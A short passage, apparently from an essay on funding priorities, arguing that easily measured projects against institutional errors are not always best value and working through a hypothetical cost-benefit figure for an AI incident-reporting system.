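Projects to reduce institutional errors are relatively easy to evaluate. A welfare agency can count wrongful suspensions before and after a reform, and field trials have shown that some tools improve on human decisions. Funders may therefore be tempted to choose projects just because their benefits can be measured, which would be a mistake because a small, certain benefit can be worse value than a large, uncertain one.

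The same reasoning can favour the shared remedies. Suppose $10 million spent on a system for reporting AI incidents saved 20,000 years of life from institutional errors and 15,000 from catastrophe. The total of 35,000 would be higher than for anything in the table except the first $10 million for institutions, even though the system would not be the best option for either problem alone.
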